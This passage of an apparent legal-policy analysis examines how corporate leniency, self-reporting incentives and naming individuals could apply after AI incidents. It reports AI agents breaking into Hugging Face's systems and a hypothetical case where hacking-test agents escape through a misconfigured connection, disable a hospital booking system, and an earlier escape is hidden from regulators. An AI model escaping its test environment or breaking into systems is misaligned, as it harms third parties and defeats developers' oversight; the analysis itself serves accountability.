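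It would have been harder to settle whether the Justice Department already knew about the misconduct. Hugging Face had contacted law enforcement before anyone knew OpenAI was the source, as Mondaq notes, and the FBI is part of the department. OpenAI could have argued that the FBI knew about the break-in but not about OpenAI's misconduct. Prosecutors could have replied that discovery was imminent, because Hugging Face had published its account on 16 July and some of the agents' requests had come from an OpenAI server.

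The aviation company AAR lost a similar argument. It reported possible bribery before learning that the government already knew, but foreign media had covered the matter and a separate source had alerted the department. Andrews and colleagues explain that prosecutors therefore did not treat the report as voluntary, though they still took 45% off the fine. OpenAI's position would have been somewhat better, since nobody had yet named it publicly, but the most likely result under the 2026 policy is a non-prosecution agreement. The company has to report to the department, so a blog post alone would not have qualified.

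To be confident of a declination, OpenAI would have had to notice the attack while it was happening and report it before Hugging Face did. Anthropic was in a better position to report first, because it found its three incidents by searching its own records and two of the affected organisations had not detected the intrusions. If those two incidents had involved a crime, reporting them to the department before the public announcement would probably have met all five conditions. So the policy gives developers a reason to monitor their agents closely, at least if they fear prosecution.

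### What counts as full cooperation

A company that reports itself has only started to earn its leniency. Under the 2025 version of the policy, it began with no cooperation credit and earned it with specific actions. It had to:

- disclose all relevant facts that were not legally privileged, including the part each individual had played;
- say which person or document each fact came from, instead of giving a general narrative;
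- provide updates while its own investigation was still under way;
- preserve documents and explain where it had found them;
- make employees available for interview, subject to their right not to incriminate themselves;
- volunteer relevant facts that nobody had asked for, and point out evidence held by others.

The 2026 policy keeps most of this and, according to Covington & Burling, adds an expectation that companies make outside agents available for interviews. Prosecutors must now consider a company's size and resources, and explain in each settlement how the company earned its credit. Clear explanations would give later companies a better idea of what prosecutors value.

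The duty to volunteer facts is the part of leniency most useful to an AI investigation. To get full credit, a company would have to disclose, for example, that it had trained its agents to collaborate, if it realised this was relevant. It would also have to name others who held evidence, such as the cloud provider if the agents had taken over a cloud customer's computers.

To count as having fixed the problem, a company must analyse its root causes and, where appropriate, correct them. It must also discipline those responsible, keep proper business records and control the use of disappearing messages. In an AI case, a serious analysis of causes would probably require experiments on the model, which US investigators have no clear power to order. Prosecutors could tell the company early on that they expect these experiments and want to see all the results, including embarrassing ones.

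Past settlements give some idea of the effort involved in earning leniency. AAR copied the contents of mobile phones, recovered deleted documents and decrypted chat messages. Albemarle dismissed 11 employees, withheld bonuses from 16 others and stopped using sales agents. Each company received a 45% reduction in its penalty.

### Judges in the UK, and races between cartels

Prosecutors in England and Wales need a judge's approval to conclude a deferred prosecution agreement. Under the Crime and Courts Act 2013, they first ask the judge, in private, whether an agreement is likely to be in the interests of justice and whether its proposed terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. They return for final approval once they have settled the terms, and the judge gives reasons in open court. American judges have much less say. In *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016), an appeals court held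 that a judge could not reject a deferred prosecution agreement for being too lenient. American prosecutors don't need a judge's approval for a declination or non-prosecution agreement.

The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery in the UK, published new guidance on corporate cooperation in April 2025. A company that reports itself promptly and cooperates fully can expect an invitation to negotiate an agreement, unless there are exceptional circumstances. A company that did not report itself may still be invited if its cooperation is exemplary. The office aims to respond to a report within 48 business hours, decide within six months whether to investigate, and finish negotiations within six months of inviting a company to begin them.

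Britain offers companies a smaller reward than the United States does. Even an exemplary company can normally expect an agreement with a financial penalty, whereas in the United States it may avoid both charges and a fine. By law, the British penalty must be broadly comparable to a fine after a guilty plea, which usually means a discount of about a third, though judges have often allowed half. Rolls-Royce received a discount of half in 2017 although it had not reported itself first. But the British process gives the public an agreed account of the facts that a judge has examined.

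These agreements would be of limited use after an AI accident. They cover only listed offences, mostly economic crimes such as fraud, bribery and money laundering. Computer misuse is not on the list. A developer whose AI agents had broken into another company's systems would qualify only if the case also involved a listed offence, such as defrauding customers by lying about its safety tests.

In both countries, leniency works differently for cartels. Only the first company to confess to price-fixing and cooperate can escape prosecution altogether, so each cartel member has to worry that another will confess first. The US Justice Department has run such a programme since 1978. An AI developer usually has no co-conspirators to race against, though it may have to race a whistleblower or, as OpenAI did, a victim investigating the same attack.

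### How large the reward must be

A company that discovers its own misconduct can disclose it and accept a known cost, or stay silent and hope that nobody finds out. If S is the penalty it would face if caught, D the penalty after disclosure, L the other costs of exposure and p the chance of being caught, it saves money by disclosing when

D + L < p(S + L).

L covers lawsuits, lost customers, legal fees and bad publicity. The company is certain to bear these costs if it discloses but may escape them by staying silent. The condition can also be written as D < pS − (1 − p)L. The penalty after disclosure, D, must therefore be lower than the expected penalty for silence, pS, by more than (1 − p)L, the costs the company could expect to avoid by staying silent.

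Take a penalty of $400 million and other costs of $100 million. Both numbers are invented.

| Chance of being caught | Expected cost of silence | D must be below | Discount must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $100m | $0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | $150m | $50m | 87.5% |
| 0.6 | $300m | $200m | 50% |
| 0.9 | $450m | $350m | 12.5% |

If S is entirely a fine, a company with a 30% chance of being caught would want a declination before it disclosed, because even the largest Part II discount would leave it paying $100 million. At a 60% chance, any discount above 50% would be enough. At 20% or less, even a complete pardon would not save the company money.

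A company that receives a declination must still give up its profits from the misconduct and compensate the victims. Those profits may be large in a bribery case, but an AI developer is unlikely to profit from an accident during a test. A declination could therefore be worth more to the developer than to a company that paid bribes, unless the victims have suffered heavy losses.

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that the state can reward reporting without weakening deterrence if it sets the penalty for those who report at, or just below, the expected penalty for those who do not. In the example with a 30% chance of being caught, a company that plans to stay silent faces an expected cost of $150 million. If D is just under $50 million, a company that plans to disclose faces almost the same cost. Misconduct is no more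 attractive than before, and the state learns about it without having to search.

A larger discount weakens deterrence. If D were zero, misconduct would cost the company only $100 million, so any misconduct that earned it between $100 million and $150 million would become profitable. Prosecutors who offer a larger discount than they need to reduce the penalty without getting anything in return.

With better detection, they don't have to make this choice. When the chance of being caught rises from 30% to 60%, the discount needed falls from 87.5% to 50% and the expected cost of misconduct doubles from $150 million to $300 million.

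Raising penalties cannot make up for weak detection. If a company has a 30% chance of being caught, a 50% discount for reporting itself is too small to make reporting worthwhile at any penalty level, because half the penalty is more than the 30% it would pay on average by staying silent.

When companies that cooperate only after being caught also get leniency, prosecutors have to offer a larger discount for early disclosure. If a company expects 45% off in that case, as AAR and Albemarle received, its penalty if caught is $220 million. At a 60% chance of being caught, D would then have to be below $92 million, a discount of 77%, which is more than Part II allows. At 30%, no discount would be enough. Andrews and colleagues report that some companies stay silent partly because they can still earn meaningful credit later. Prosecutors can't abolish that credit, because they also need help with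 incidents that are already public, but they should keep it well below the reward for coming forward.

The formula also shows that leniency can add little incentive to disclose where the legal penalty is small. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If a company faced one such penalty and $100 million in other costs of exposure, disclosing would save it money only if its chance of being caught were above 99%, even if the state waived the entire penalty.

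### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the company already knows what happened. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman, 1997) points out that a company that looks for misconduct makes its own punishment more likely, because the search produces evidence. Suppose D is $100 million and a developer has a 30% chance of being caught if it does not search. A search would leave records and witnesses that raise the chance to 50%. After a search, disclosure would cost $200 million and silence an expected $250 million, so the company would disclose. But not searching has an expected cost of $150 million, so the company would rather not search.

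Arlen and Kraakman propose making the penalty depend on whether the company monitored its staff, investigated suspicions and reported what it found. Even companies that did all three would still face some liability. For AI developers, this could mean a much heavier penalty for failing to search transcripts after a warning sign. Anthropic searched without such a rule, but only after OpenAI's announcement drew attention to the problem.

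The formula also treats the government as a single body. The Justice Department cannot promise leniency on behalf of state attorneys general, the FTC, the European Commission or private plaintiffs, and any of them may use what the company discloses, as Alabama did with OpenAI's blog post. A company also does not know its chance of being caught, which can rise suddenly when a victim publishes its logs and may fall when a new administration changes its priorities. Prosecutors can reduce one source of doubt by telling companies early whether they qualify, which they are supposed to do "as soon as practicable" under the 2026 policy.

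Early information can also be worth more than the formula allows for. If a faulty model is still running, or other developers have trained theirs in the same way, an early report could prevent another incident. Prosecutors might then reasonably offer more than the minimum leniency and accept slightly weaker deterrence.

Finally, managers decide whether a company discloses an incident. A manager who approved a dangerous test may lose their job or face charges if the company discloses it, even when disclosure would save the shareholders $100 million. A discount on the company's fine would not persuade that manager to disclose.

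## Leniency for naming individuals

US prosecutors give a company no leniency for cooperating unless it hands over the facts about the people involved in the misconduct. This condition helps prosecutors find the managers responsible, but it can also give a manager who has something to hide a stronger reason to stop the company from reporting at all.

### From the Yates memo to the 2026 policy

Sally Yates, then the deputy attorney general, introduced the condition in a 2015 memo to federal prosecutors, *Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing*. Prosecutors had previously treated a company's willingness to identify wrongdoers as one factor among several. To get any credit under the memo, a company had to identify everyone involved in or responsible for the misconduct, whatever their rank, and provide all relevant facts about them. A company that chose not to find out who was responsible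 also got no credit.

Yates also tried to stop prosecutors from dropping cases against individuals to get a quick corporate settlement. A settlement could not give employees immunity except in extraordinary circumstances or where an approved policy allowed it. If prosecutors settled with the company while cases against individuals were still open, they needed a plan to finish those cases before the legal deadline for bringing charges. If they charged no individuals, they had to record why and get a senior official's approval.

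Rod Rosenstein, who held the same post in November 2018, narrowed the condition to people who were "substantially involved in or responsible for" the crime. In his speech *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Delivers Remarks*, he said that identifying everyone had seemed a great idea to him at first, but it proved impractical when prosecutors alleged that many employees' routine work was part of an illegal scheme. In some cases, prosecutors had not strictly enforced the requirement because doing so would have delayed settlements. In civil cases, he allowed partial credit for useful help, but none for a company that hid wrongdoing by its senior managers or directors.

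In October 2021 another deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, restored the duty to report on everyone involved. According to Jenner & Block's *Deputy Attorney General Announces Significant Changes to DOJs Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies*, she argued that government investigators are often "better situated" to judge who is to blame, and said the change would not lead to unfair prosecutions of "minimal participants". A year later, in *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies*, Monaco (2022) warned that companies would risk their credit if they delayed disclosing important facts they had found about individuals, because evidence fades and the deadline for charges can pass. She also told prosecutors to try to finish individual cases before the corporate settlement or at the same time.

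Law firms differ on whom a company must identify under the March 2026 policy. Debevoise & Plimpton says that a company must provide the facts about all individuals "involved in or responsible for" the misconduct, and Winston Taylor's *DOJ Launches New Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) also describes a duty to identify everyone involved. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* limits the duty to those "substantially involved". The broader reading is more likely, since the new policy is based on a May 2025 policy in which the US Department of Justice used the broader wording. The difference matters a lot to an AI developer because hundreds of people may have contributed to a model.

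### Why prosecutors want names

A company pays a fine with its shareholders' money. Rosenstein said that corporate cases often penalise innocent employees and shareholders without effectively punishing the people who made the decisions. An executive who approved a dangerous test may have collected a bonus and moved to another company by the time of the settlement. Executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves, so the fear of one should make managers more careful.

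Prosecutors also learn more by investigating individuals. Yates reasoned that a company acts only through people, so investigating them is the most efficient way to establish what the company did. Employees who know they are under investigation may also give evidence against their superiors.

But the last section's formula for disclosure treated the company as a single decision-maker, and a manager's calculation is different. Suppose a manager can expect a personal loss *m*, such as dismissal or a prosecution, if the company reports an incident. If the manager keeps it quiet, there is a chance *p* of discovery, which would bring the same loss plus an extra penalty *c* for hiding it. The manager does better by reporting when

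*m* < *p*(*m* + *c*), which is the same as *c* > *m*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The extra penalty for hiding the incident has to be more than 2.3 times the original loss if the chance of discovery is 30%, but only two-thirds of that loss if the chance is 60%. A duty to name people raises *m*, so on its own it makes silence more attractive to anyone who expects to be named.

Authorities can reduce this problem by keeping the penalty for honest mistakes close to zero and punishing concealment far more heavily. A company can also reduce it by letting directors who had no part in the events decide whether to report. The leniency rule works best in a company that has already done this, because those directors can save the shareholders money by naming someone other than themselves.

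### What a cooperating company has to do

In practice, a company that wants credit goes through roughly these steps:

1. It secures the messages and files of the people who may have been involved. Monaco wanted companies to hand over first whatever bore most on individuals' guilt, including their communications during the period of the misconduct.
2. It settles with prosecutors who will interview each witness first. Prosecutors can ask the company to postpone an interview, but under the 2026 policy the request must serve a "specific investigative purpose", according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.
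3. Its lawyers interview the employees. They should warn each one that they represent the company and that it may pass the answers to the government.
4. It passes on what it finds as it goes. The people it names can include customers, competitors and contractors.
5. It makes employees available to prosecutors, including former ones where it can.
6. It disciplines those responsible. Under the 2025 policy, which the new one follows on this point, that includes people who failed in oversight and those who supervised the area where the crime occurred.
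7. If it settles before the individual cases are over, it keeps supplying information. Yates wanted the agreement to state a penalty for stopping.

A company does not have to show that any of these people committed a crime. If it cannot obtain some evidence, or is legally barred from sharing it, the company has to explain the obstacle to prosecutors, as Global Compliance News (2018) reported when the department added this allowance.

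### How often prosecutors charge individuals

The best-known count is in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, in which law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged officers or employees of only 104 of the companies, or 34%. They charged 414 people, most of them middle managers. The total included 26 chief executives, 28 chief financial officers, 13 presidents and 59 vice-presidents, together about 30% of those charged.

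Prosecutors won convictions against about three-quarters of the 414, with 266 guilty pleas and 42 convictions at trial. Garrett still found quite high numbers of acquittals and dismissals, and the sentences were typically light. Some companies whose employees were never charged had caused great harm. Garrett gives the example of General Motors, which signed a deferred prosecution agreement after concealing defects that killed more than a hundred people.

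These figures end before the Yates memo, so they show the problem it was meant to solve but not whether it worked. Newer figures are patchy. The Department of Justice's *Corporations & Individuals Charged* (2025) covers only antitrust cases, in which prosecutors charged 91 companies and 275 individuals from 2016 to 2025. That is about three people for every company, but the table does not match the people to the companies. Cartel cases are also unusual because prosecutors can get witnesses by sparing the employees of the company that confesses, then use its evidence to pursue the staff of its rivals. The Yates memo expressly allowed this.

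A charge also does not guarantee a trial. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, reviewed the leniency agreements of 2023. In one sanctions case, prosecutors charged three people in North Korea and China, which have no extradition agreements with the United States. In a bribery case involving AT&T Illinois, by contrast, they charged the company's former president.

In Britain, several companies accepted deferred prosecution agreements and prosecutors then failed to convict anyone they had charged.

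| Company | Year of agreement | What happened to the individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Sarclad | 2016 | A jury acquitted three people in 2019 |
| Rolls-Royce | 2017 | The Serious Fraud Office closed its inquiry in 2019 without charging anyone |
| Tesco | 2017 | A judge threw out the case against two executives in 2018, and prosecutors offered no evidence against a third in 2019 |
| Serco Geografix | 2019 | The trial of two executives collapsed in 2021 because prosecutors had failed to disclose documents properly |
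| Güralp Systems | 2019 | A jury acquitted three people the same year |
| G4S Care & Justice | 2020 | Prosecutors dropped the case against three executives in 2023 |

The Tesco case is the most troubling of these. The supermarket accepted a statement of facts that named the three executives as knowing about its misstated profits. They had no chance to contest it when a judge approved the agreement. A judge later examined the evidence against two of them and found it too weak to put to a jury. The statement became public in January 2019, after all three had been cleared.

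A company may accept such an account because settling costs less than a trial, even if the account could not be proved against any particular person. Someone facing prison has a strong reason to contest it. The acquittals do not show that the companies' accounts were false, and the Serco trial ended because of the prosecutors' mistakes. In the Rolls-Royce case, several people pleaded guilty to US charges over part of the same bribery. But the British record is a good reason to treat what a company says about its staff as a lead, and to keep employees' names out of a published statement of facts until their cases are over.

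### Junior staff and the company's lawyers

Critics fear that companies will name junior employees to protect senior ones. Executives may choose the lawyers who run the inquiry, and junior staff usually leave the clearest records, because they typed the commands. Yates acknowledged that senior executives may be insulated from the day-to-day work in which misconduct occurs. She told prosecutors to compare the company's account with their own findings and make sure it did not play down anyone's role.

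Garrett's figures are consistent with scapegoating, but middle managers may really have committed most of the crimes. The check that Yates ordered also depends on the prosecutors' independent evidence. After an AI incident they may have very little, so they should insist that lawyers who report to uninvolved directors run the inquiry, and ask for the records of every approval given by anyone senior to the people the company names.

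A second worry is that employees will stop talking. An engineer who hears the lawyers' warning knows that a careless answer could reach a prosecutor and that refusing to answer could get them fired. The sensible course is to hire a lawyer and say as little as possible. Yates expected the pressure to produce witnesses against senior people. In a bribery case it may, because the participants know what they did and have information to trade for leniency. But an engineer trying to explain why a model misbehaved often has only a guess, which investigators need to hear early and a frightened employee will withhold.

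Pressure on employees can also ruin a prosecution. The accounting firm KPMG, which faced charges over tax shelters, had traditionally paid its staff's legal fees. Policy at the time let prosecutors count such payments against a company. KPMG capped the fees, made them depend on cooperation with the government and cut them off when an employee was indicted. The firm got a deferred prosecution agreement. In *United States v. Stein* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the government was responsible for KPMG's conduct and had violated the employees' right to a lawyer, and it upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 people. The trial judge had separately barred prosecutors from using statements that KPMG had pressured two of them into making.

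The department changed its policy in August 2008 and told prosecutors to stop considering whether a company pays its employees' legal fees. A developer can therefore pay for independent lawyers for its engineers without losing credit for cooperating. Investigators should welcome this, because an employee with good advice is more likely to talk and the resulting evidence is more likely to hold up in court.

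*United States v. Connolly* (2019) concerned interviews at Deutsche Bank during an investigation into interest-rate manipulation. The bank had required a trader, Gavin Black, to answer its lawyers' questions or lose his job. The judge found that prosecutors had in effect outsourced their investigation to the bank and directed much of what its lawyers did. Black's answers therefore counted as compelled by the government, which could not use them against him. She refused to overturn his conviction on this ground because prosecutors had not relied on those answers. An appeals court later reversed the conviction, but for lack of evidence that the submitted rates were false.

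The US Department of Justice's 2025 policy seems designed to avoid a repeat. Prosecutors can ask a company to postpone an interview, but the department promises that they will not "affirmatively direct" the company's internal investigation. That restriction is awkward after an AI incident, when prosecutors might badly want to tell a developer what to look for.

Prosecutors can direct experiments on a model more freely than interviews with people, because rerunning a model forces nobody to testify and so does not raise the right against self-incrimination. They can therefore say which question they need an experiment to answer without much risk to a later trial. But the promise in the 2025 policy is not limited to interviews, so they should leave the design of the experiment to the developer and ask for all the results. They should be more careful still with interviews, and conduct the important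 ones themselves.

### Who would be named after an AI incident?

The duty to name people suits bribery, where someone made the payment and someone approved it. A harmful AI incident may follow from dozens of choices about training, testing and release, most of which looked reasonable at the time. In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing how well its agents can hack when the agents reach the internet through a badly configured connection and shut down a hospital's booking system for two days. The developer's report to a federal agency leaves out an earlier escape.

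| Employee | What they did | Named if the crime is the attack? | Named if the crime is the false report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Added tasks that rewarded agents for sharing passwords, after a normal review | Only under the broad wording | No |
| Network engineer | Left the connection open by mistake | Probably, even under the narrow wording | No |
| Safety researcher | Reported the earlier escape and advised a pause | As a witness | As a witness |
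| Test manager | Read the warning, made a partial fix and restarted the test | Yes | Only if they knew of the omission |
| Vice-president | Saw the warning and approved the restart to meet a release date | Yes | Only if they knew of the omission |
| Head of policy | Deleted the earlier escape from the report | No | Yes |

The company cannot draw up the list until someone has decided what the misconduct was. If prosecutors can prove only the false report, as in the Cruise case, the company must certainly name one person but might not have to name either of the managers who accepted the danger. If they treat the attack as the crime, the broad wording could require the company to list everyone who worked on the training tasks. Rosenstein's objection to the broad wording applies fully here, because many employees do this work routinely.

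The network engineer is the obvious scapegoat. The engineer's mistake is easy to demonstrate, it explains how the agents got out, and no executive made it. But it appears to be an honest error, since the engineer did not know that the connection was open and a second person should have checked. The training engineer also made an honest error if nobody foresaw what the tasks would teach. An investigator would check this by reading the change logs and reviews and asking whether similar changes had caused trouble before. Dismissing either engineer would teach their colleagues to hide mistakes.

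The test manager and the vice-president accepted a known risk, which is not necessarily wrong. Measuring a dangerous capability always involves some risk, and a manager who reads a warning, fixes what seems to be the cause and records the reasons may have acted responsibly. The investigator needs to know how serious the warning was, what the fix was supposed to achieve, whether either of them had the authority to approve the restart and who objected. The release date counts against the vice-president, particularly if the researcher had asked for only a few more days. Rosenstein's stated aim of learning "who authorized the misconduct, and what they knew about it" is most useful here.

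The head of policy concealed a fact from someone entitled to it. The crucial evidence is the earlier draft of the report and proof that the head of policy knew the deleted passage was true and important. If the head of policy had left the escape out through ignorance, that would have been an error, and the blame might have moved to whoever failed to pass on the warning.

These differences should decide what happens to each person. Under the formula above, a developer's staff will readily report honest errors if reporting does them little harm. A decision to take a known risk should be examined more closely, and should lead to dismissal or a lawsuit if it was indefensible and to prosecution if it was criminally reckless. Concealment should carry the heaviest penalty, because investigators depend on people who know about an incident to report it.

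An AI developer can also blame the model, a scapegoat that a bank lacks. A company can describe at length how its agents deceived, schemed and broke out, and say very little about the people who set them to work. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had the same imbalance because of the terms it was written under. An investigator can guard against this by asking for a list of decisions before a list of names. For each significant choice about training, testing and release, the developer would state who proposed it, who approved it, what they had been told and whether anybody disagreed. This makes it harder to blame only the person nearest the fault, and it identifies people who objected and may be willing to talk.

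### Protecting staff who talk to investigators

The safety researcher in the example is the most valuable witness and has the most to fear from the company. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, gives such people some protection. It bars a developer from retaliating against a covered employee who gives information to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate the problem, and from using a contract or policy to prevent the employee from doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's rules on safety and transparency.

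An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. This demanding standard would help an employee whose employer cites an unrelated breach of policy. The court can order the developer to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees.

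Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. An investigator should ask for those briefings early, because they show which warnings reached senior leaders and when.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The safety researcher would qualify, but the network engineer and the training engineer probably would not, and contractors are excluded. The law also sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk, so a worker who saw agents break into a company like Hugging Face might do better to report that the developer had ignored its own published safety framework, which is illegal regardless of the damage.

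The list of protected recipients is also short. It leaves out journalists, members of the public and outside researchers, so these provisions don't protect an employee for being frank with METR. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI gave such frankness as its reason for firing him.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. California generally protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law to the government or a supervisor, but an AI accident may not involve a breach. Under federal law, anyone who retaliates against a person for giving a law-enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal crime can go to prison for up to ten years. This protects contractors as well as engineers, but not someone who talks to a safety investigator about an accident that broke no law. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protect contractors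 and suppliers' staff as well as employees.

These protections do not give immunity to anyone who took part in the misconduct. The test manager could safely report the vice-president to the attorney general and still face charges over the restart. The protections also do not oblige a developer to let its staff speak to an investigator who has no legal powers. A developer that wants its staff to help can promise in writing that anyone may speak to the investigators without a manager present, that confidentiality agreements do not apply to those conversations, and that it will not discipline anyone for an honest misjudgment about what they were allowed to share.

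## What leniency agreements have achieved

US prosecutors have signed more than 600 deferred and non-prosecution agreements since the early 1990s, but nobody has shown that the agreements make companies behave better. Researchers can find companies that offended again, but they cannot tell how a company would have behaved if it had been convicted instead. Individual cases are more useful for planning an AI investigation. Boeing, Uber and Cruise are especially relevant because each hid facts from a federal regulator and got leniency for it, and hiding facts from a regulator may be the easiest crime to charge after an AI incident.

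### How many agreements there are

The Justice Department keeps an internal list of its corporate settlements but does not publish it. The best public substitute is the Corporate Prosecution Registry, a database run by the law schools of the University of Virginia and Duke University. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jon Ashley on the Corporate Prosecution Registry*, the registry contained 3,485 corporate cases of all kinds, and Ashley, a librarian who helped build it, had filed a freedom of information request for the department's list. Without that list, outsiders cannot tell which cases the registry is missing.

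The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 152 agreements dating from 1993 to 2009. By 2019 the total had reached 535, according to Progressive Charlestown's *Sweet Deals for Corporate Wrongdoers* (2019), which reported a study by Public Citizen. Much of the growth came from large firms. *The evolution of corporate criminal settlements* (Alexander, 2015) found that only eleven criminal cases against public companies ended in a settlement of any kind in 1997. The number began to grow rapidly around 2005 and had increased fourfold by 2011.

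Prosecutors have since used the agreements less. They signed 45 in 2020 and 32 in 2021, according to Public Citizen's *Enforcement Abyss*. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2024 Year-End Update* counted 22 in 2024, against 75 corporate guilty pleas. A company that settles with prosecutors today is therefore more likely to plead guilty than to get one of these agreements.

Other countries rely on settlements too. In a 2019 study of foreign bribery, the OECD found that authorities had resolved 78% of nearly 900 cases without a trial. But that figure includes guilty pleas in some countries, and the United States accounted for a large share of the cases.

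### Reoffending and breach

The most detailed count of repeat offenders is Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* (Claypool, 2019), which used registry data to identify 38 companies that had signed an agreement and later faced federal criminal enforcement again, or about one for every 14 agreements. In 21 of the 38 cases, the new enforcement action came during the earlier agreement or so soon afterwards that Public Citizen considered the company in apparent breach. According to a shorter version of the study with the same title, the department did not hold any of the 21 companies accountable for the apparent breach.

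Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, gave a higher figure in 2021, saying that 10–20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. The two figures are compatible because Claypool checked whether companies that had signed agreements offended later, while Monaco checked whether companies in current cases had settled earlier. Giant companies that settle several times count more heavily in her figure.

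Neither figure shows whether leniency failed. Both exclude undetected crimes, and a bank with 200,000 employees has far more chances to reoffend than a small manufacturer. The second offence may also have happened in another country, under different managers, twenty years after the first.

The more serious problem is the lack of a comparison group. If 7% of companies reoffend after an agreement, leniency looks good if 15% would have reoffended after a conviction, and bad if only 3% would have. Simply comparing them with convicted companies would not settle this, because prosecutors choose who gets leniency. They may choose companies that have already reformed, which would make the agreements look effective, or companies so large that prosecutors are reluctant to convict them, which would make the agreements look ineffective.

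Amanda Agan, Jennifer Doleac and Anna Harvey solved a similar problem by studying people in Massachusetts accused of minor crimes, whose cases went more or less by chance to strict or lenient prosecutors. Defendants who avoided prosecution because they got a lenient prosecutor were much less likely to face new charges. This study would be hard to repeat for companies, because there are few of them and their cases do not go to prosecutors by chance. A more practical study would match companies by size, industry and offence, and measure their later conduct using regulators' inspection records as well as new prosecutions.

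The department could have started such a study long ago. In 2009, GAO found that the department had no measures of whether the agreements worked and recommended that it develop some (NCJRS Virtual Library, *Corporate Crime*, 2009).

Formal findings of breach are rare but do happen. In 2015 the department ended an agreement with the Swiss bank UBS over interest-rate manipulation, after the bank's traders had also misbehaved in currency markets. UBS pleaded guilty and paid $203 million. In 2023 the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson pleaded guilty and paid about $207 million on top of its 2019 bribery settlement, because it had failed to hand over evidence it promised under that settlement. Prosecutors said the failure had prevented them from charging certain individuals. Ericsson's breach is probably the most relevant to an AI investigation, because the company received leniency before it had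 delivered all the evidence.

### Did more generous terms bring more disclosures?

The best evidence that leniency encourages companies to report their own misconduct comes from the US Department of Justice, which began a trial of larger penalty discounts for foreign bribery in April 2016. Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, reported that the department's bribery unit received 30 voluntary disclosures in the next 18 months, compared with 18 in the previous 18 months.

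The increase of two-thirds is based on small numbers. If companies had been equally likely to report in either period, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine. When the department launched the trial, it also announced that it was adding ten prosecutors to the unit, and the FBI had created three new bribery squads. Companies may therefore have come forward because they thought they were more likely to be caught. The formula for disclosure predicts more reports whether the cause was leniency or fear of detection.

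In 2024 another official said that the department's criminal division had received nearly twice as many disclosures in 2023 as in 2021. The division had increased its discounts in January 2023, but 2021, a pandemic year, is a weak baseline. The department does not publish the reports themselves, so outsiders cannot tell how many revealed a serious crime that the department would otherwise have missed.

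The OECD studied 427 foreign-bribery cases that had ended by 2014 and found that about a third had reached the authorities through self-reporting. So companies do sometimes report themselves, even though bribes can stay hidden for years. But the study could not include bribes that remained secret, which are the ones a better reward would need to uncover.

Changes in enforcement also make it hard to judge any of these policies by their results. *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (2020) compared the last 20 months of the Obama administration with the first 20 of the Trump administration, and found a sharp fall in corporate penalties and in prosecutions of public companies and banks. If companies expect lighter punishment when they are caught, even a generous discount for confessing is worth less to them.

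### The fear of another Arthur Andersen

Defenders of the agreements often cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. In March 2002 prosecutors charged it with obstructing an investigation by destroying documents about its client Enron, the collapsed energy company. Its clients left before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The firm had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. In 2005, when little of the firm remained, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had not properly required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong.

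Prosecutors had destroyed a firm that was never validly convicted, and their successors understandably wanted another option. In 2008 the department told prosecutors that these agreements occupy "an important middle ground" between dropping a case and convicting a company (quoted in Haugh and McCartney, 2024). Prosecutors can also use them to get victims paid and companies reformed without waiting years for a trial.

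But Andersen was unusual. Its business depended on its reputation for honesty, and a convicted accounting firm could not go on auditing public companies. Enron's collapse had also exposed it to enormous lawsuits. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff looked for public companies that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. This suggests that most large companies can survive a conviction, but it doesn't prove that conviction is harmless, because prosecutors may have offered leniency to the most fragile companies. The oil company BP, for example, survived after pleading guilty to manslaughter over the Deepwater Horizon disaster and losing access to new federal contracts for over a year.

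An AI developer is more like BP than Andersen in this respect. After a conviction, it could lose government contracts and some customers, but no law would stop it from training or selling models. Before prosecutors accept that a conviction would put a developer out of business, they should ask which contracts or licences it would lose and who could waive the loss. If a company seems too fragile to convict now, it will seem just as fragile if it later breaks its agreement, so the threat of prosecution behind the agreement is hard to believe.

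### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Pilots were unfamiliar with changes Boeing had made to MCAS, an automatic system that affects the flight controls. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing accepted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided how much training airline pilots would need. The department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States.

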